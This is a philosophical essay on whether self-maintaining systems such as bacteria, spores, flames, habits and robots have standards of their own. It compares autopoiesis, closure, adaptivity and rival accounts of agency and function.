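Many theoretical biologists think that self-maintenance explains how an organism can have a standard of its own. An organism has to keep itself in existence, so some things help it and others harm it, whether or not anybody gave it a goal. But it takes several steps to get from "has to keep itself in existence" to "has a standard", and people disagree about nearly all of them.

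### Systems that produce themselves

In the early 1970s, two biologists in Santiago, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, looked for the simplest form of organization that makes something alive. They thought that explaining life through genes and the mind through information processing left out the organism as an active whole. They proposed autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce and destroy components. These components must continuously regenerate the network that produces them and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

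A bacterium meets both requirements. It takes in sugar through its membrane, a thin film of fatty molecules. Enzymes, which are mostly proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, break the sugar down and release energy. Ribosomes use that energy to make more proteins, including new enzymes. Some of the enzymes make fatty molecules, which join the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes, ribosomes and raw materials close together. If it burst, they would drift apart and most of the reactions would soon stop. These processes therefore form a loop, in which each depends on the others.

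A car factory is also a network of processes, but it produces cars, and cars don't repair its robots or form its walls. The factory could switch to making refrigerators and still work. Cells release products too, such as the alcohol that yeast makes, but a yeast cell that made alcohol and no membrane would soon die.

Maturana and Varela called living things "autopoietic machines". By "machine" they meant a system defined by its organization, whatever its materials. They also treated living things as deterministic and denied that they have purposes. An observer who watches a bacterium approach sugar may speak of its goal, but on their original view the chemistry is just one reaction after another. So they saw no conflict between being alive and being a deterministic machine, and they weren't offering a theory of what matters to organisms. Varela later changed his mind about purposes, but the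 definition of autopoiesis stayed much the same, so he needed another argument to support them.

### Something to lose

Varela found that argument in the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who started from metabolism. An organism constantly replaces its matter and would die if it stopped, whereas a stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, without having to do anything. Jonas concluded that an organism's existence is its own achievement. The organism has a certain freedom, since it doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it is also needy, since it always depends on getting new ones.

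Jonas thought that value came into the world with mortality. Nothing could help or harm a thing that was bound to exist whatever happened. A thing that can perish needs some conditions and must avoid others, so its surroundings matter to it. An organism maintains a particular form of activity, and Jonas thought that lasting longer has value only as the continuation of that activity. If the point were to last as long as possible, life should never have started, since stones last longer than organisms.

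Weber and Varela combine this with autopoiesis and claim that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". On their account, an organism has a basic purpose, to maintain its identity, and the things around it get their meaning from that purpose. Sucrose, for example, would have the same structure, dissolve in water and be able to form a gradient on a lifeless planet, but it is food only because some organism's metabolism uses it to continue. They therefore distinguish an organism's environment, meaning the physical influences on it, from its world, meaning those influences as they bear on its continued existence, which excludes most of what happens in the environment.

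Weber and Varela give a reason why the inputs that affect an organism count for it, but they don't explain how it filters out the others, which was the problem for Dennett's third robot. That robot kept adding to its list of things to ignore. A bacterium doesn't need such a list, because the colour of the walls has no effect on it, but the colour of the walls has no effect on a thermostat either.

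Weber and Varela trace the idea of a self-producing whole to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1790 that an organism is both cause and effect of itself. A tree grows leaves, for instance, and the leaves feed the tree. Kant thought people cannot help describing organisms in terms of purposes, but can't know whether the purposes are really there. Weber and Varela think people can know. One reason is that scientists now understand much better how matter organizes itself. The other comes from Jonas, who held that only a living being can recognize life. On this view, we know from our own experience what it is to want to go on living, and we can recognize the same striving in other organisms, even in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical.

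The appeal to experience is the weaker reason. The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward criticized it in 2016 as a kind of anthropomorphism. A person's wish to live is good evidence about people, and perhaps about animals with similar brains. But a person doesn't experience the metabolism of her liver cells, although each cell maintains itself at least as actively as a bacterium does. If metabolism were enough to produce a striving that we can experience, it would be odd that we experience almost none of the striving in our own cells. The argument is more promising if it relies on how organisms work rather than on what it is like to be one.

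### Better and worse

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo accepted much of this but found a gap in it. In a 2005 paper, he pointed out that autopoiesis is all or nothing. A bacterium in rich broth and one ten minutes from starvation are equally autopoietic, because both produce themselves. The definition gives no reason to call one condition better than the other as long as both cells are alive. It also doesn't imply that a cell will do anything about its situation. One can imagine a cell that produces itself as it drifts through the water, doesn't respond when the sugar thins out, and dies when the sugar is gone.

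Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity, which a graph can illustrate. The horizontal axis shows a cell's energy reserve, and the vertical axis shows the saltiness of its interior. A dot marks the cell's present condition, and an arrow on the dot shows which way that condition is changing and how fast. A closed loop around the dot marks the limits of survival, and the cell dies if the dot crosses it. Autopoiesis by itself only distinguishes being inside the loop from being outside it. A system is adaptive if, at least in some circumstances, it responds differently depending on whether its arrow points toward the loop or away from it, and if its response slows or reverses a drift toward the loop before the dot crosses it.

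Suppose that a cell needs at least 20 units of energy to survive. One cell has 50 units and is losing 5 a minute, so it has

(50 − 20) / 5 = 6 minutes

to live. Another has only 30 units but is gaining 2 a minute. The poorer cell is in less danger, which is why Di Paolo's definition refers to the direction of change as well as the distance from the edge. If the richer cell responds by swimming somewhere that cuts its loss to 1 unit a minute, it has 30 minutes instead of 6. This already counts as adaptive, although the cell is still heading for the edge. If it finds enough sugar to start gaining energy, the drift has reversed.

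It isn't clear, though, that adaptivity is what makes one condition better than another. A biologist could rank the two cells by how long they would last even if neither of them detected anything. A poison that shortens a cell's life seems clearly bad for the cell even if the cell can't detect it. Di Paolo would object that the biologist's ranking isn't the cell's own. But we can distinguish what matters to the cell from whether the cell attends to it. The limits of survival determine what matters, if anything does, and adaptivity determines whether the cell attends to it, so a cell with no adaptivity may have a great deal at stake and do nothing about it.

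Adaptivity is also not enough without autopoiesis or something like it. A thermostat responds when a room drifts toward 19 degrees and reverses the drift, but its own survival does not depend on this, because a room at 10 degrees would not damage it. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity to autopoiesis rather than replacing autopoiesis with it. He also put more weight on precariousness, the fact that an organism's parts decay unless its own activity keeps renewing them.

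### What has to depend on what

The word "self-production" doesn't specify what produces what. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) object that the theory of autopoiesis never made this explicit, which makes it hard to see how a cell differs from any other circular chain of events. In the water cycle, for example, sea water evaporates, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back into the sea, but we don't consider the cycle an organism.

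They answer by distinguishing processes from constraints. Processes are changes in a system, such as chemical reactions. A constraint affects a process but isn't changed by it while the process lasts. When a ball rolls down a ramp, the ramp is a constraint because it determines where the ball goes and is unchanged afterwards. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, but the sugar in the reaction is not, because the reaction uses it up.

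Whether something is a constraint depends on the timescale. Suppose an enzyme splits 100 sugar molecules a second and lasts ten hours. Over one second the sugar changes and the enzyme doesn't, so the enzyme is a constraint on the splitting. Over a day the enzyme is itself a product, which the cell builds and then breaks down after it has split 3.6 million molecules. This is how an enzyme can both control the cell's chemistry and depend on it.

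The ball does nothing to keep the ramp in existence. In a cell, by contrast, constraints channel processes that maintain other constraints. Montévil and Mossio speak of closure when a set of constraints depend on one another in this way, so that each one needs others in the set and also helps to maintain others. A small part of the bacterium shows the pattern:

- Ribosomes control the assembly of proteins, including the enzymes that make fatty molecules.
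- These enzymes control the reactions that supply the membrane.
- The membrane keeps in the raw materials that the cell needs to build ribosomes.

A real cell has thousands of such dependencies. The water cycle has none, because its stages turn into one another, and the main things that channel water, such as gravity and mountains, don't need rain to exist.

A cell with closure still depends on its surroundings. Sugar and other materials must flow in and waste must flow out, or the constraints would decay. Montévil and Mossio borrow part of their explanation from Stuart Kauffman, who later co-wrote the paper about the engine block. In a car engine, the cylinder walls make hot gas push the pistons instead of expanding in all directions. This constraint turns released energy into useful work, but none of that work builds cylinders, whereas a cell uses the work its constraints make possible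 to rebuild those constraints.

They also drew on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, but found his version of closure too abstract to guide research. Their own version makes the contrast with machines more definite. They note that the components of a computer don't disintegrate when somebody takes the computer apart. The robot vacuum's motor, casing and battery all constrain processes, and the motor depends on the battery for power. But no part depends on the others for its continued existence, and the motor would probably outlast the vacuum if it were stored separately.

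Montévil and Mossio leave open whether some complex chemical systems that aren't alive might have closure, and whether closure is enough to define life. If closure is the source of an organism's standard, some nonliving things may therefore have a standard too.

### Norms without a history

A critic can object that natural selection, not the organism, set the standard. On one popular account of biological function, this is right. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped the owners of earlier hearts leave more offspring, so a heart that doesn't pump fails by a standard its ancestors set.

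Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, has long argued for grounding norms in the present instead. He distinguishes two ways in which things last. A rock lasts until something hits it, because breaking it takes energy. An organism lasts by staying active. Its activity keeps it far from equilibrium, the state in which energy and matter have evened out and nothing more happens by itself. For Bickhard, a part or activity serves a function for a system if it helps keep the system away from equilibrium. Functions are therefore always relative to a system. A parasite's heart, for example, is useful to the parasite but bad for the host.

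Bickhard gives special importance to systems that can switch between activities as conditions change. A bacterium can do this, by swimming on or tumbling, but a candle flame cannot. In such a system, an activity can be a mistake. Swimming on helps the bacterium only if there is food ahead, so by swimming on it in effect presupposes that there is. If the chemical that keeps it swimming isn't food, the bacterium's needs, not anyone's opinion, make that presupposition false. Jaeger and colleagues rely on Bickhard when they claim that an organism's present organization presupposes its own future states.

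Bickhard argues against the historical account with an imaginary lion that comes into existence by accident, molecule for molecule identical to a real one. On the historical account, its heart has no function because the lion has no ancestors. Yet the heart pumps blood, and the lion will die if its heart stops. This suggests that the lion's needs don't depend on its past, which gives defenders of the present-tense reading of "own standard" a good reply to the claim that evolution designs organisms just as engineers design machines.

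The historical account has an advantage in explaining parts that have never worked. If a lamb is born with a useless eye, that eye has never helped keep the lamb alive. On Bickhard's account, it is therefore not obvious that the eye has a function it could fail to perform, although any vet would say that something is wrong with it. A defender can answer that the rest of the lamb's body would use a working eye if it had one. That is plausible, but it makes the standard depend on what the body would do under different conditions, which is harder to establish than what it is doing now.

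### Three conditions for agency

Self-maintenance might explain how things can be good or bad for an organism without making it an agent. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) try to say what else an agent needs. Researchers had usually defined an agent as anything that senses and acts in pursuit of goals, which leaves "acts" and "goals" unexplained. *Defining Agency* proposes three conditions for agency instead.

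*Individuality* means that the system itself draws the boundary between it and its surroundings. An observer can treat a desk, a lamp and a pen as a single workplace, but nothing about these objects makes them one thing. Barandiaran and colleagues quote Jonas's remark that we accord an artefact its identity, whereas an organism owns its identity. If every identity came from an observer, the observer's own identity would require another observer, and so on. Robots usually count as individuals only because people assembled their parts or find them useful as a whole.

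*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of its interaction with its surroundings and doesn't merely undergo it. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and is still doing something. They also considered statistical measures of influence. These have trouble with the difference between a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it, since their movements through the air may be nearly the same. What distinguishes the diver is that her own muscles brought the fall about. In simplified form, they write:

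dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

change in p = H(S)

where S is the state of the system, E the state of its surroundings, and p some of the conditions that shape F and G. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each of the two affects the other. The equation for p isn't, because there the system changes the terms of the interaction. For the diver, p includes whether she has rock under her feet. The system doesn't have to do this all the time, but it must do it repeatedly and systematically.

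*Normativity* means that the system regulates the interaction by a standard it generates itself, so the regulation can succeed or fail. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease start in her own body, but they aren't actions because they don't serve any norm of hers.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
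|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell that water enters by passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the cell benefits | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The robot vacuum, which isn't in their table, seems to pass the asymmetry test. Its internal state determines when it turns, speeds up or leaves the carpet, and so changes how the room affects it. Even a thermostat changes the room it measures. If the vacuum isn't an agent, individuality and normativity must exclude it, and on this account both come from self-maintenance.

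Barandiaran and colleagues define the core of an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The agent also adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of these processes. The definition doesn't mention metabolism. They hold that living in conditions that demand such adjustment is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that patterns of brain activity or social habits might form self-sustaining networks too. The definition also doesn't require indeterminism or rule out algorithms.

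### The bacterium in the sugar

*E. coli* easily passes the test of individuality. It makes its own membrane and replaces its enzymes, and if it stops, it soon ceases to exist as a distinct individual.

Its swimming also meets the condition of asymmetry. When sugar binds to the receptors, an enzyme attached to them becomes less active, and the cell makes less of the signalling molecule that causes the flagella to reverse. These reversals cause tumbles, so the cell tumbles less often and swims for longer between tumbles. The bacterium can't stop water molecules from knocking it off course, but through its tumbling it controls how long it keeps going in a given direction, and this changes which chemicals reach it next. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium encounters only a series of rising and falling intensities, and that the gradient, as something spread out in space, belongs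 to the observer's description.

The normativity condition is harder to meet. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the bacterium meets it because its swimming both depends on its metabolism and sustains it. But much of *E. coli*'s swimming doesn't depend very directly on metabolism. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that the bacteria swim toward some chemicals they can't use, such as D-fucose, which resembles the sugar galactose closely enough to bind to the same receptor. Mutants that couldn't digest galactose still swam toward it. The receptors evidently respond to a molecule's shape, whether or not it feeds the cell.

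In a footnote to *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues regard a subsystem that regulates behaviour by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole system, as an external constraint, and they don't count its norm as the agent's own. The galactose receptor looks rather like such a subsystem. It is a little like the vacuum's battery threshold, except that the bacterium built the receptor itself.

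*E. coli* has other ways of steering. One of its receptors, Aer, responds to changes in the cell's own energy production, so the bacterium tends to keep swimming in the same direction where its metabolism is going well, whatever the reason. This fits the condition much better. Potter and Mitchell's point that the cell's metabolic state alters its response to the same stimulus also supports the case. So *E. coli*, the favourite example of something with its own standard, probably does qualify, but only part of its behaviour fits the theory's description.

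A defender could correctly reply that even the galactose receptor serves the bacterium, since galactose is usually food and the cell must keep rebuilding the receptor out of what it eats. But then the bacterium differs from the vacuum in what makes and maintains its sensor, and no longer in how the sensor regulates behaviour.

### From a fact to a norm

For the bacterium, the reasoning that leads from self-maintenance to value goes like this:

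1. The bacterium's parts decay, and it will cease to exist unless its own activity renews them.
2. Swimming toward sugar contributes to this activity.
3. Whether the bacterium reaches sugar therefore affects whether it goes on existing, and no designer or observer decided that it should.
4. So reaching sugar is a success for the bacterium, and missing it is a failure.
5. So sugar is good for the bacterium.

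A biochemist could confirm the first three steps without using a word like "success". The fourth step introduces success and failure, and it isn't obvious what justifies them. David Hume complained about writers who move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Barandiaran and colleagues seem to do this when they write that precariousness implies that there is something an organism "ought" to do.

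Weber and Varela contrast organisms with planets, which cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. But a bacterium can't fail to follow them either. Its chemistry obeys the same laws when it starves as when it thrives. The bacterium continues in one case and not in the other, and nothing in physics makes one outcome better. Organisms usually continue from one moment to the next, but that doesn't make continuing the standard for them. If what regularly happens to a thing set its standard, dying could be a standard too, since Weber and Varela call death a final certainty.

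The most modest reply is that the "ought" is conditional. The bacterium ought to find sugar if it is to continue, which doesn't imply a moral duty to eat. This avoids Hume's complaint, but conditional norms are easy to find. The vacuum ought to have an empty dust bag if it is to clean the carpet. Defenders must explain why continuing has a special status for the bacterium that cleaning doesn't have for the vacuum.

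Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, offer such an explanation. They argue that an organism determines itself because the effects of its activity help determine the conditions of its own existence. Most things with a purpose don't do this. A knife exists because it cuts, but only because a cutler wanted something that cuts. A ribosome exists partly because ribosomes help maintain the cell that builds them, whether or not anyone wants them to. If a thing's purpose is the effect that explains why it exists, organisms have purposes of their own, and continuing to exist isn't a condition that an observer picked from a list.

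This is the best of the replies, and it makes it reasonable to say that the standard belongs to the bacterium. It shows less about whether meeting the standard is good. A family feud can also last because of its effects, with each act of revenge provoking the next, but nobody thinks that revenge is good for the feud. Mossio and Bich can answer that a feud lacks closure, since they don't count every circular process as closure. One may still ask why a circle of mutually dependent constraints should create value when a circle of insults and reprisals doesn't. Closure makes a system more of an individual, which is a reason to think that there is something for sugar to be good *for*, but it doesn't by itself show that sugar is good for it.

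Jonas thought that value is already present in a living being's concern for itself, so he would not have tried to derive it, and that we know this because we are living beings. If he is right, the biologist's description seems neutral only because it leaves that concern out. This reply works well for people, but for bacteria it depends on the doubtful inference from our experience to theirs.

Defenders can also reply that the objection may rule out too much. People say that water is good for a geranium and frost is bad for it, without supposing that the geranium feels anything. If facts about how a thing lives can never imply that something is good for it, these ordinary claims are either wrong or really about what is good for the gardener. Some philosophers accept this because they hold that nothing can be good or bad for a being without experiences or desires. Others find it more plausible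 that frost harms even wild plants that no gardener has ever seen.

Things can be good for a bacterium in the sense that water is good for a geranium, and this is enough to give the bacterium a standard of its own. But supporters of the theory often write as if they had established something richer. Jaeger and colleagues first say that the basic norm for an organism is to do what keeps it alive, which requires nothing more than the geranium has. When they link this norm to relevance, however, they say that you can't realize what is relevant to you if you don't "truly want or desire anything". A geranium needs water but doesn't, as far as anyone knows, want it, and the argument from self-maintenance has so far established only that organisms have needs.

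## Whether an agent must maintain itself

If self-maintenance gives an organism a standard of its own, anything else that maintains itself in the same way should have one too. If self-maintenance is the only source of such standards, nothing that doesn't maintain itself should have one. Both predictions are hard to reconcile with some cases.

### Flames, storms and spores

A candle flame keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, and the liquid wax climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns, which supplies more heat. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. None of these processes would last long without the others, so the flame seems to fit the core of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, a network of processes that enable one another and would run down in isolation. A hurricane sustains itself in a similar way. Warm sea water evaporates, and the vapour rises and condenses, releasing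 heat that draws in more moist air.

Hardly anyone wants to call these things agents. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) says that hurricanes "just are", whereas living things have goals, but that repeats the intuition without explaining it. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) mentions the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee's condition that an agent must be able to select between alternatives and not merely follow a course that physical laws determine. This excludes the flame, but the robot vacuum selects between cleaning and recharging. If the condition also requires some exemption from those laws, it isn't clear that a bacterium meets it.

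Adaptivity is a better criterion because it excludes both hurricanes and flames. A hurricane drifting toward cold water does nothing to counter the drift, and its own rotation tends to push it slowly toward the pole, where the water is colder. The flame is a harder case because it shrinks when less wax reaches it and so uses less. But Di Paolo's definition requires a different response when the supply is falling than when it is rising, and at any given supply the flame burns the same way in both cases.

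Adaptivity isn't enough either. In many gas heaters, a small pilot flame warms a sensor whose current holds the gas valve open, so the flame maintains its own fuel supply. Suppose an engineer adds a part that opens the valve wider whenever the flame starts to shrink. The flame and valve together can now detect and reverse a drift toward extinction, but they still lack closure because the flame doesn't build or repair the valve. Excluding all these cases requires both adaptivity and closure. Requiring both seems principled, since theorists introduced the two conditions for other reasons.

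Dormant spores are a harder case. When food runs out, some bacteria, such as *Bacillus subtilis*, turn into spores with a tough coat and almost no detectable metabolism. A spore can last for many years without renewing its parts, then become an ordinary bacterium again when certain nutrients reach its receptors. In this respect it is more like a vacuum with a flat battery than a starved *E. coli*.

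The spore also keeps selecting what is relevant while its metabolism is nearly at a standstill. In 2022 Kikuchi and colleagues reported in *Science* that a dormant spore keeps a sort of running total of its brief encounters with nutrients, releasing some of its stored potassium each time and germinating once it has released enough.

Defenders could say that the spore has no standard until it germinates, although its receptors distinguish food from other chemicals throughout dormancy. Or they could say that it has one because a self-maintaining cell built it and it can become such a cell again. The second answer is more sensible, but it relies on the spore's past and future, and the present-tense reading of "own standard" was supposed to make history unnecessary. Montévil and Mossio could reply that closure always depends on the timescale, and that the spore's parts do depend on one another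 over a whole cycle of growth and dormancy. They would then have to limit how long a timescale can be.

### Acting against survival

A prisoner on hunger strike acts as deliberately as anyone, but she doesn't judge her actions by whether they meet her body's needs. She follows the news and the government's statements closely, and food is relevant to her mainly as something to refuse.

Self-maintenance theorists can accept this. The prisoner couldn't go on hunger strike if her body stopped working, and the strike puts pressure on the government only because she needs food. Being a self-maintaining system may therefore be a precondition for having any standards, even if maintaining herself isn't the standard she uses. This reply is hard to refute, since every person who sacrifices herself is alive when she decides to. But the argument for the bacterium's standard was that sugar keeps the bacterium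 going, and no such argument explains why the prisoner cares about a change in the law.

A honeybee stings a mammal without deliberating, and doing so usually kills her because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears her abdomen. This seems to count against the view that an agent must maintain itself. One answer is that the self-maintaining system is the colony. That isn't far-fetched, because workers raise the larvae that will replace them, build the comb, and keep the brood at about 35°C by shivering or fanning, which gives the colony something like closure and adaptivity.

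This answer needs limits, though. Barandiaran and colleagues didn't count a kitten warmed by its mother as an agent. Tomczyk reports Fred Cummins's argument that if we treat mother and kitten as one system, the source of the movement lies inside it, and the system meets all three of their conditions. If an observer could widen the boundary whenever a behaviour harmed an individual, almost any behaviour could count as self-maintenance. The colony qualifies because of how its members depend on one another, whereas the mother cat would live well without the kitten.

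A father who dies pushing his daughter out of the path of a lorry isn't part of a colony in that sense. Natural selection explains his action more easily, because parents who protect their children tend to leave more descendants. It is harder to explain an adoptive father's doing the same this way. One can call his love a misfiring of a disposition that evolved for genetic children, but he has made no mistake by any standard he would recognise. He seems to have acted neither for his own survival nor for the success of his genes.

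### Swimming toward the wrong sugar

Adler's bacteria swim toward fucose although they can't digest it. A defender of self-maintenance can cite this as a real example of Bickhard's point that a bacterium can be mistaken to swim somewhere, given what it needs.

A critic will say that the bacterium's history explains the error better. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's historical account of function, the receptor's function is to lead cells to galactose, because doing so helped their ancestors. The receptor fails when it leads a cell to fucose. History also explains why the receptor responds to fucose, which the cell's present needs don't explain. Presumably the ancestors seldom met fucose where there was no useful sugar.

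Dennett made a related point with a vending machine that accepts American quarters and a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In New York, accepting the Panamanian coin is an error. If somebody then installs the machine in Panama because it takes the local coin, accepting that coin is correct and accepting a quarter is the error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that errors in organisms likewise depend on what natural selection has kept their parts for.

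The two accounts disagree when something helps an organism now but did not help its ancestors. Suppose a mutant bacterium can digest fucose, and its receptor leads it to some. On the account based on the bacterium's needs, it succeeds as soon as it reaches its first meal. On Millikan's account, leading the cell to fucose becomes a function of the receptor only after it has helped some generations of descendants, and until then it is a lucky accident. The first account seems better if we are asking what is good for this cell, since the cell is already thriving. So the critic is right about why the receptor exists, but what makes its effects good or bad for the bacterium now is a separate question.

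It would help the defender if bacteria could correct such errors. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) point out that bacteria turn away from sugars and amino acids that normally attract them when the concentration is high enough to upset their water balance or acidity. They also discuss *E. coli*, which turns down the genes it uses for breathing oxygen when it gets warmer, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. After experimenters reversed the relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki take this as evidence that the organism's own organization sets the rule. This example is less helpful to the defender, because the change occurred in a population over generations of selection, and they don't describe any single cell revising its rule.

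### Where other accounts find the standard

Dennett's *intentional stance* does not depend on what keeps a system in existence. Someone who takes this stance predicts what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. If this works much better than predicting from the system's physics or design, Dennett saw no further question about whether it really has beliefs and desires. He was willing to count even the thermostat as a minimal case. The hunger striker's behavior is easy to predict this way, but assuming that a flame wants wax adds nothing to a prediction based on chemistry.

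The difficulty is that we can describe anything as pursuing a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which we could say has the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock whose goal is to roll downhill. The same problem arises in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, where a reward of zero for every action is consistent with any behaviour because no action is worse than another. We need a further principle to pick out the meaningful goals, such as Dennett's test of usefulness. Abel and colleagues think that every condition for agency, including where the agent's boundary lies, depends on an arbitrary choice of this kind.

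That is a serious problem for anyone who infers goals from behaviour alone, but less so for self-maintenance theorists, who look at what a system needs to exist. A bacterium without energy falls apart however we describe it. But someone still has to choose how much mutual dependence counts as closure and over what period, as the spore example showed.

The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes being an agent from behaving as if one were. In a 2018 passage quoted in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, he explains that we liken an organism to an agent because its evolved traits serve survival and reproduction. He told Quanta Magazine that "agency" is often just a fancy word for flexible behaviour. On this view, the bee behaves as if she wanted to protect the genes she shares with her colony, while the hunger striker actually wants something.

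The theoretical biologist James DiFrisco goes further, holding that the goal of a behaviour is whatever aspect of reproductive success it serves, and that nobody can test whether an organism devises its own goals unless the organism can report on its mental states. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that agency in her sense is a physical capacity that involves no conscious desire, and that researchers can test for it. The *Quanta* essay argues that organisms do set their own goals, using the example of a hare that runs from a fox. The hare had no goal of escaping that fox until the fox appeared, and no gene specified that it should turn left. But a goal can arise on the spot without being the system's own. The robot vacuum doesn't try to reach its charger until its battery runs low, and no line of its program mentions the sofa it steers around on the way.

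*The Deliberation Model* compares organisms with a robot lawnmower. It argues that if natural selection has "pre-decided" how an organism responds to each situation, then selection is the real cause of its behaviour, and self-maintenance is only the work of a sophisticated automaton. It therefore attributes agency only where evolution has left the choice open and the organism must weigh several goals. The paper suggests that no algorithm can determine what the organism does in such cases, and cites a theorem about decisions with incomplete information. But that theorem is about determining whether a good enough plan exists, and an animal or a program can act on a rough rule without determining that.

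People who work on AI often start from feedback instead. *Feedback is central to agency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, so that it and its surroundings move toward a target state from many starting points. A thermostat is adaptive in this sense, but a car that follows a memorised list of turns is not. A self-driving car that simulates many plans and picks one has feedback at two levels, because the search homes in on a good plan and the car then homes in on its destination. The essay adds that trees regrow lost limbs and shift their roots when the water moves, without running any search that we know of.

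In *Against Mind Blindness*, the biologist Levin objects to sharp categories such as "organism" and "machine". He compares them to the categories people used before a theory of electromagnetism united phenomena that had seemed unrelated. He thinks agency is a matter of degree, which can be found by testing which way of influencing a system works best. To change what a clock does, one has to alter its parts, but with a thermostat one can just change the set point. One can train a dog with rewards and give a person reasons.

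The table gives the verdicts these accounts seem to imply, though their supporters haven't discussed every case.

| Account | Source of the standard | Flame | Dormant spore | Stinging bee | Hunger striker | Thermostat, vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | what keeps the system in existence | no agent | disputed | agent, or part of one | agent, though her standard needs explaining | no agents |
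| Intentional stance | the goals that best predict it | no agent | barely an agent | agent | agent | barely agents |
| Selected function | effects that past selection favoured | no function | functions intact | sting does its job | evolved abilities, used for something else | functions from their makers |
| Okasha | fitness, or real intentions | neither | as if an agent | as if an agent | real agent | neither |
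| Feedback | the target state | barely | little until it germinates | agent | agent | agents |
| Levin | the goals that best allow prediction and control | little or none | a little | some | a great deal | a little |

Most rival accounts can explain more easily than self-maintenance theories how an agent can pursue something other than its own survival, but they struggle to explain what makes a goal the agent's own. A thermostat has a target whether a resident, a burglar or a power surge set it, and neither the feedback account nor Levin's experiments would show whose target it is. The selected-function account does give a definite answer, but it bases the bee's standard on her ancestors' success, and she has no more control over that than the vacuum has over its battery threshold.

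### Habits that keep themselves going

Di Paolo, Barandiaran and others who developed Varela's ideas call their approach enactivism. *Sensorimotor agency*, a chapter of a 2017 book by Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran, gives an enactivist explanation of standards that go beyond survival. Animals with rich ways of sensing and moving have interests other than staying alive, and the chapter traces these interests to a network of precarious patterns of activity that support one another. The simplest such pattern is a habit. As *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* explains the idea, a habit prompts its own repetition, and each repetition makes the habit last longer.

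A small calculation shows how a habit can have something like a life of its own. Suppose that a habit loses a fifth of its strength every day, gains 2 points when the person exercises it, and prompts her to do so only while its strength is at least 5. If she exercises it daily, its strength stays at 10, because

0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10

If she has no opportunity, the strength falls to 8, then 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. After four days the habit no longer prompts her, and it dies out. Like Di Paolo's cell, the habit can therefore survive only within limits, and some events are good or bad for it. *Bringing Forth Within* makes the same point about real habits, which may depend on how often people repeat them and on having the right objects and company.

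What a habit needs to continue can differ from what the body needs to survive. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* applies the theory to addiction and other bad habits. A smoker notices the tobacconist's shop and the time since her last cigarette. Both are relevant by the standard of her habit, even though smoking damages her lungs. The habit can continue only while she is alive, but her body's needs don't determine which habits she has.

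The theory can treat a hunger striker in the same way, as maintaining a political identity even though this harms her body. That is plausible for someone who has campaigned for decades, but it is a poor description of the father in front of the lorry. He acts because he cares about his daughter, not so that he can go on being a devoted father, since he is about to die. A defender can say that his devotion grew out of self-sustaining habits and now has an object of its own. But then self-maintenance explains only how he came to have the standard he acts by, since that standard is no longer the continuation of anything in him.

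### Groups and people with phones

If patterns of activity can have standards, the system that has them needn't be a single organism. Tomczyk considers a person working out a problem with a smartphone, where each step on the screen depends on the person's last action and vice versa. She argues that the person and phone together form a system that meets the three conditions for agency, although the system as a whole isn't alive. But she says the person supplies the intention and the value, and the system meets the conditions of normativity and asymmetry because of its living parts. If so, the example shows little about whether something without living parts could have a standard.

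Groups are more promising. Tomczyk's example is a queue, which makes people wait their turn although no outside authority imposes the rule. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that a social system consists of communications, rather than people, and that these communications produce further ones. John Mingers objected that Luhmann never explains how communications produce anything without the people who make them. Mingers also pointed out that a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once. This makes a group different from a cell, which produces its own enzymes, though a long-lived institution does train its members and may keep a rule that none of them would have chosen. Tomczyk concludes that agency doesn't require biological life, but leaves open whether somebody could build an artificial agent.

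### Whether this lets in software

The arithmetic of the habit above would fit into a dozen lines of code. *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* describes a far more elaborate computer model, and compares its habits to a cell's metabolism because both are self-maintaining and precarious. It also calls the habits dissipative, a word physicists use for structures, such as flames, that last only while energy flows through them. The paper notes that it doesn't mean the word in the thermodynamic sense, since the model contains no thermodynamics. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* describes robots built on the same principle, and suggests that a habit that must sustain itself opens the possibility of "having a problem of your own".

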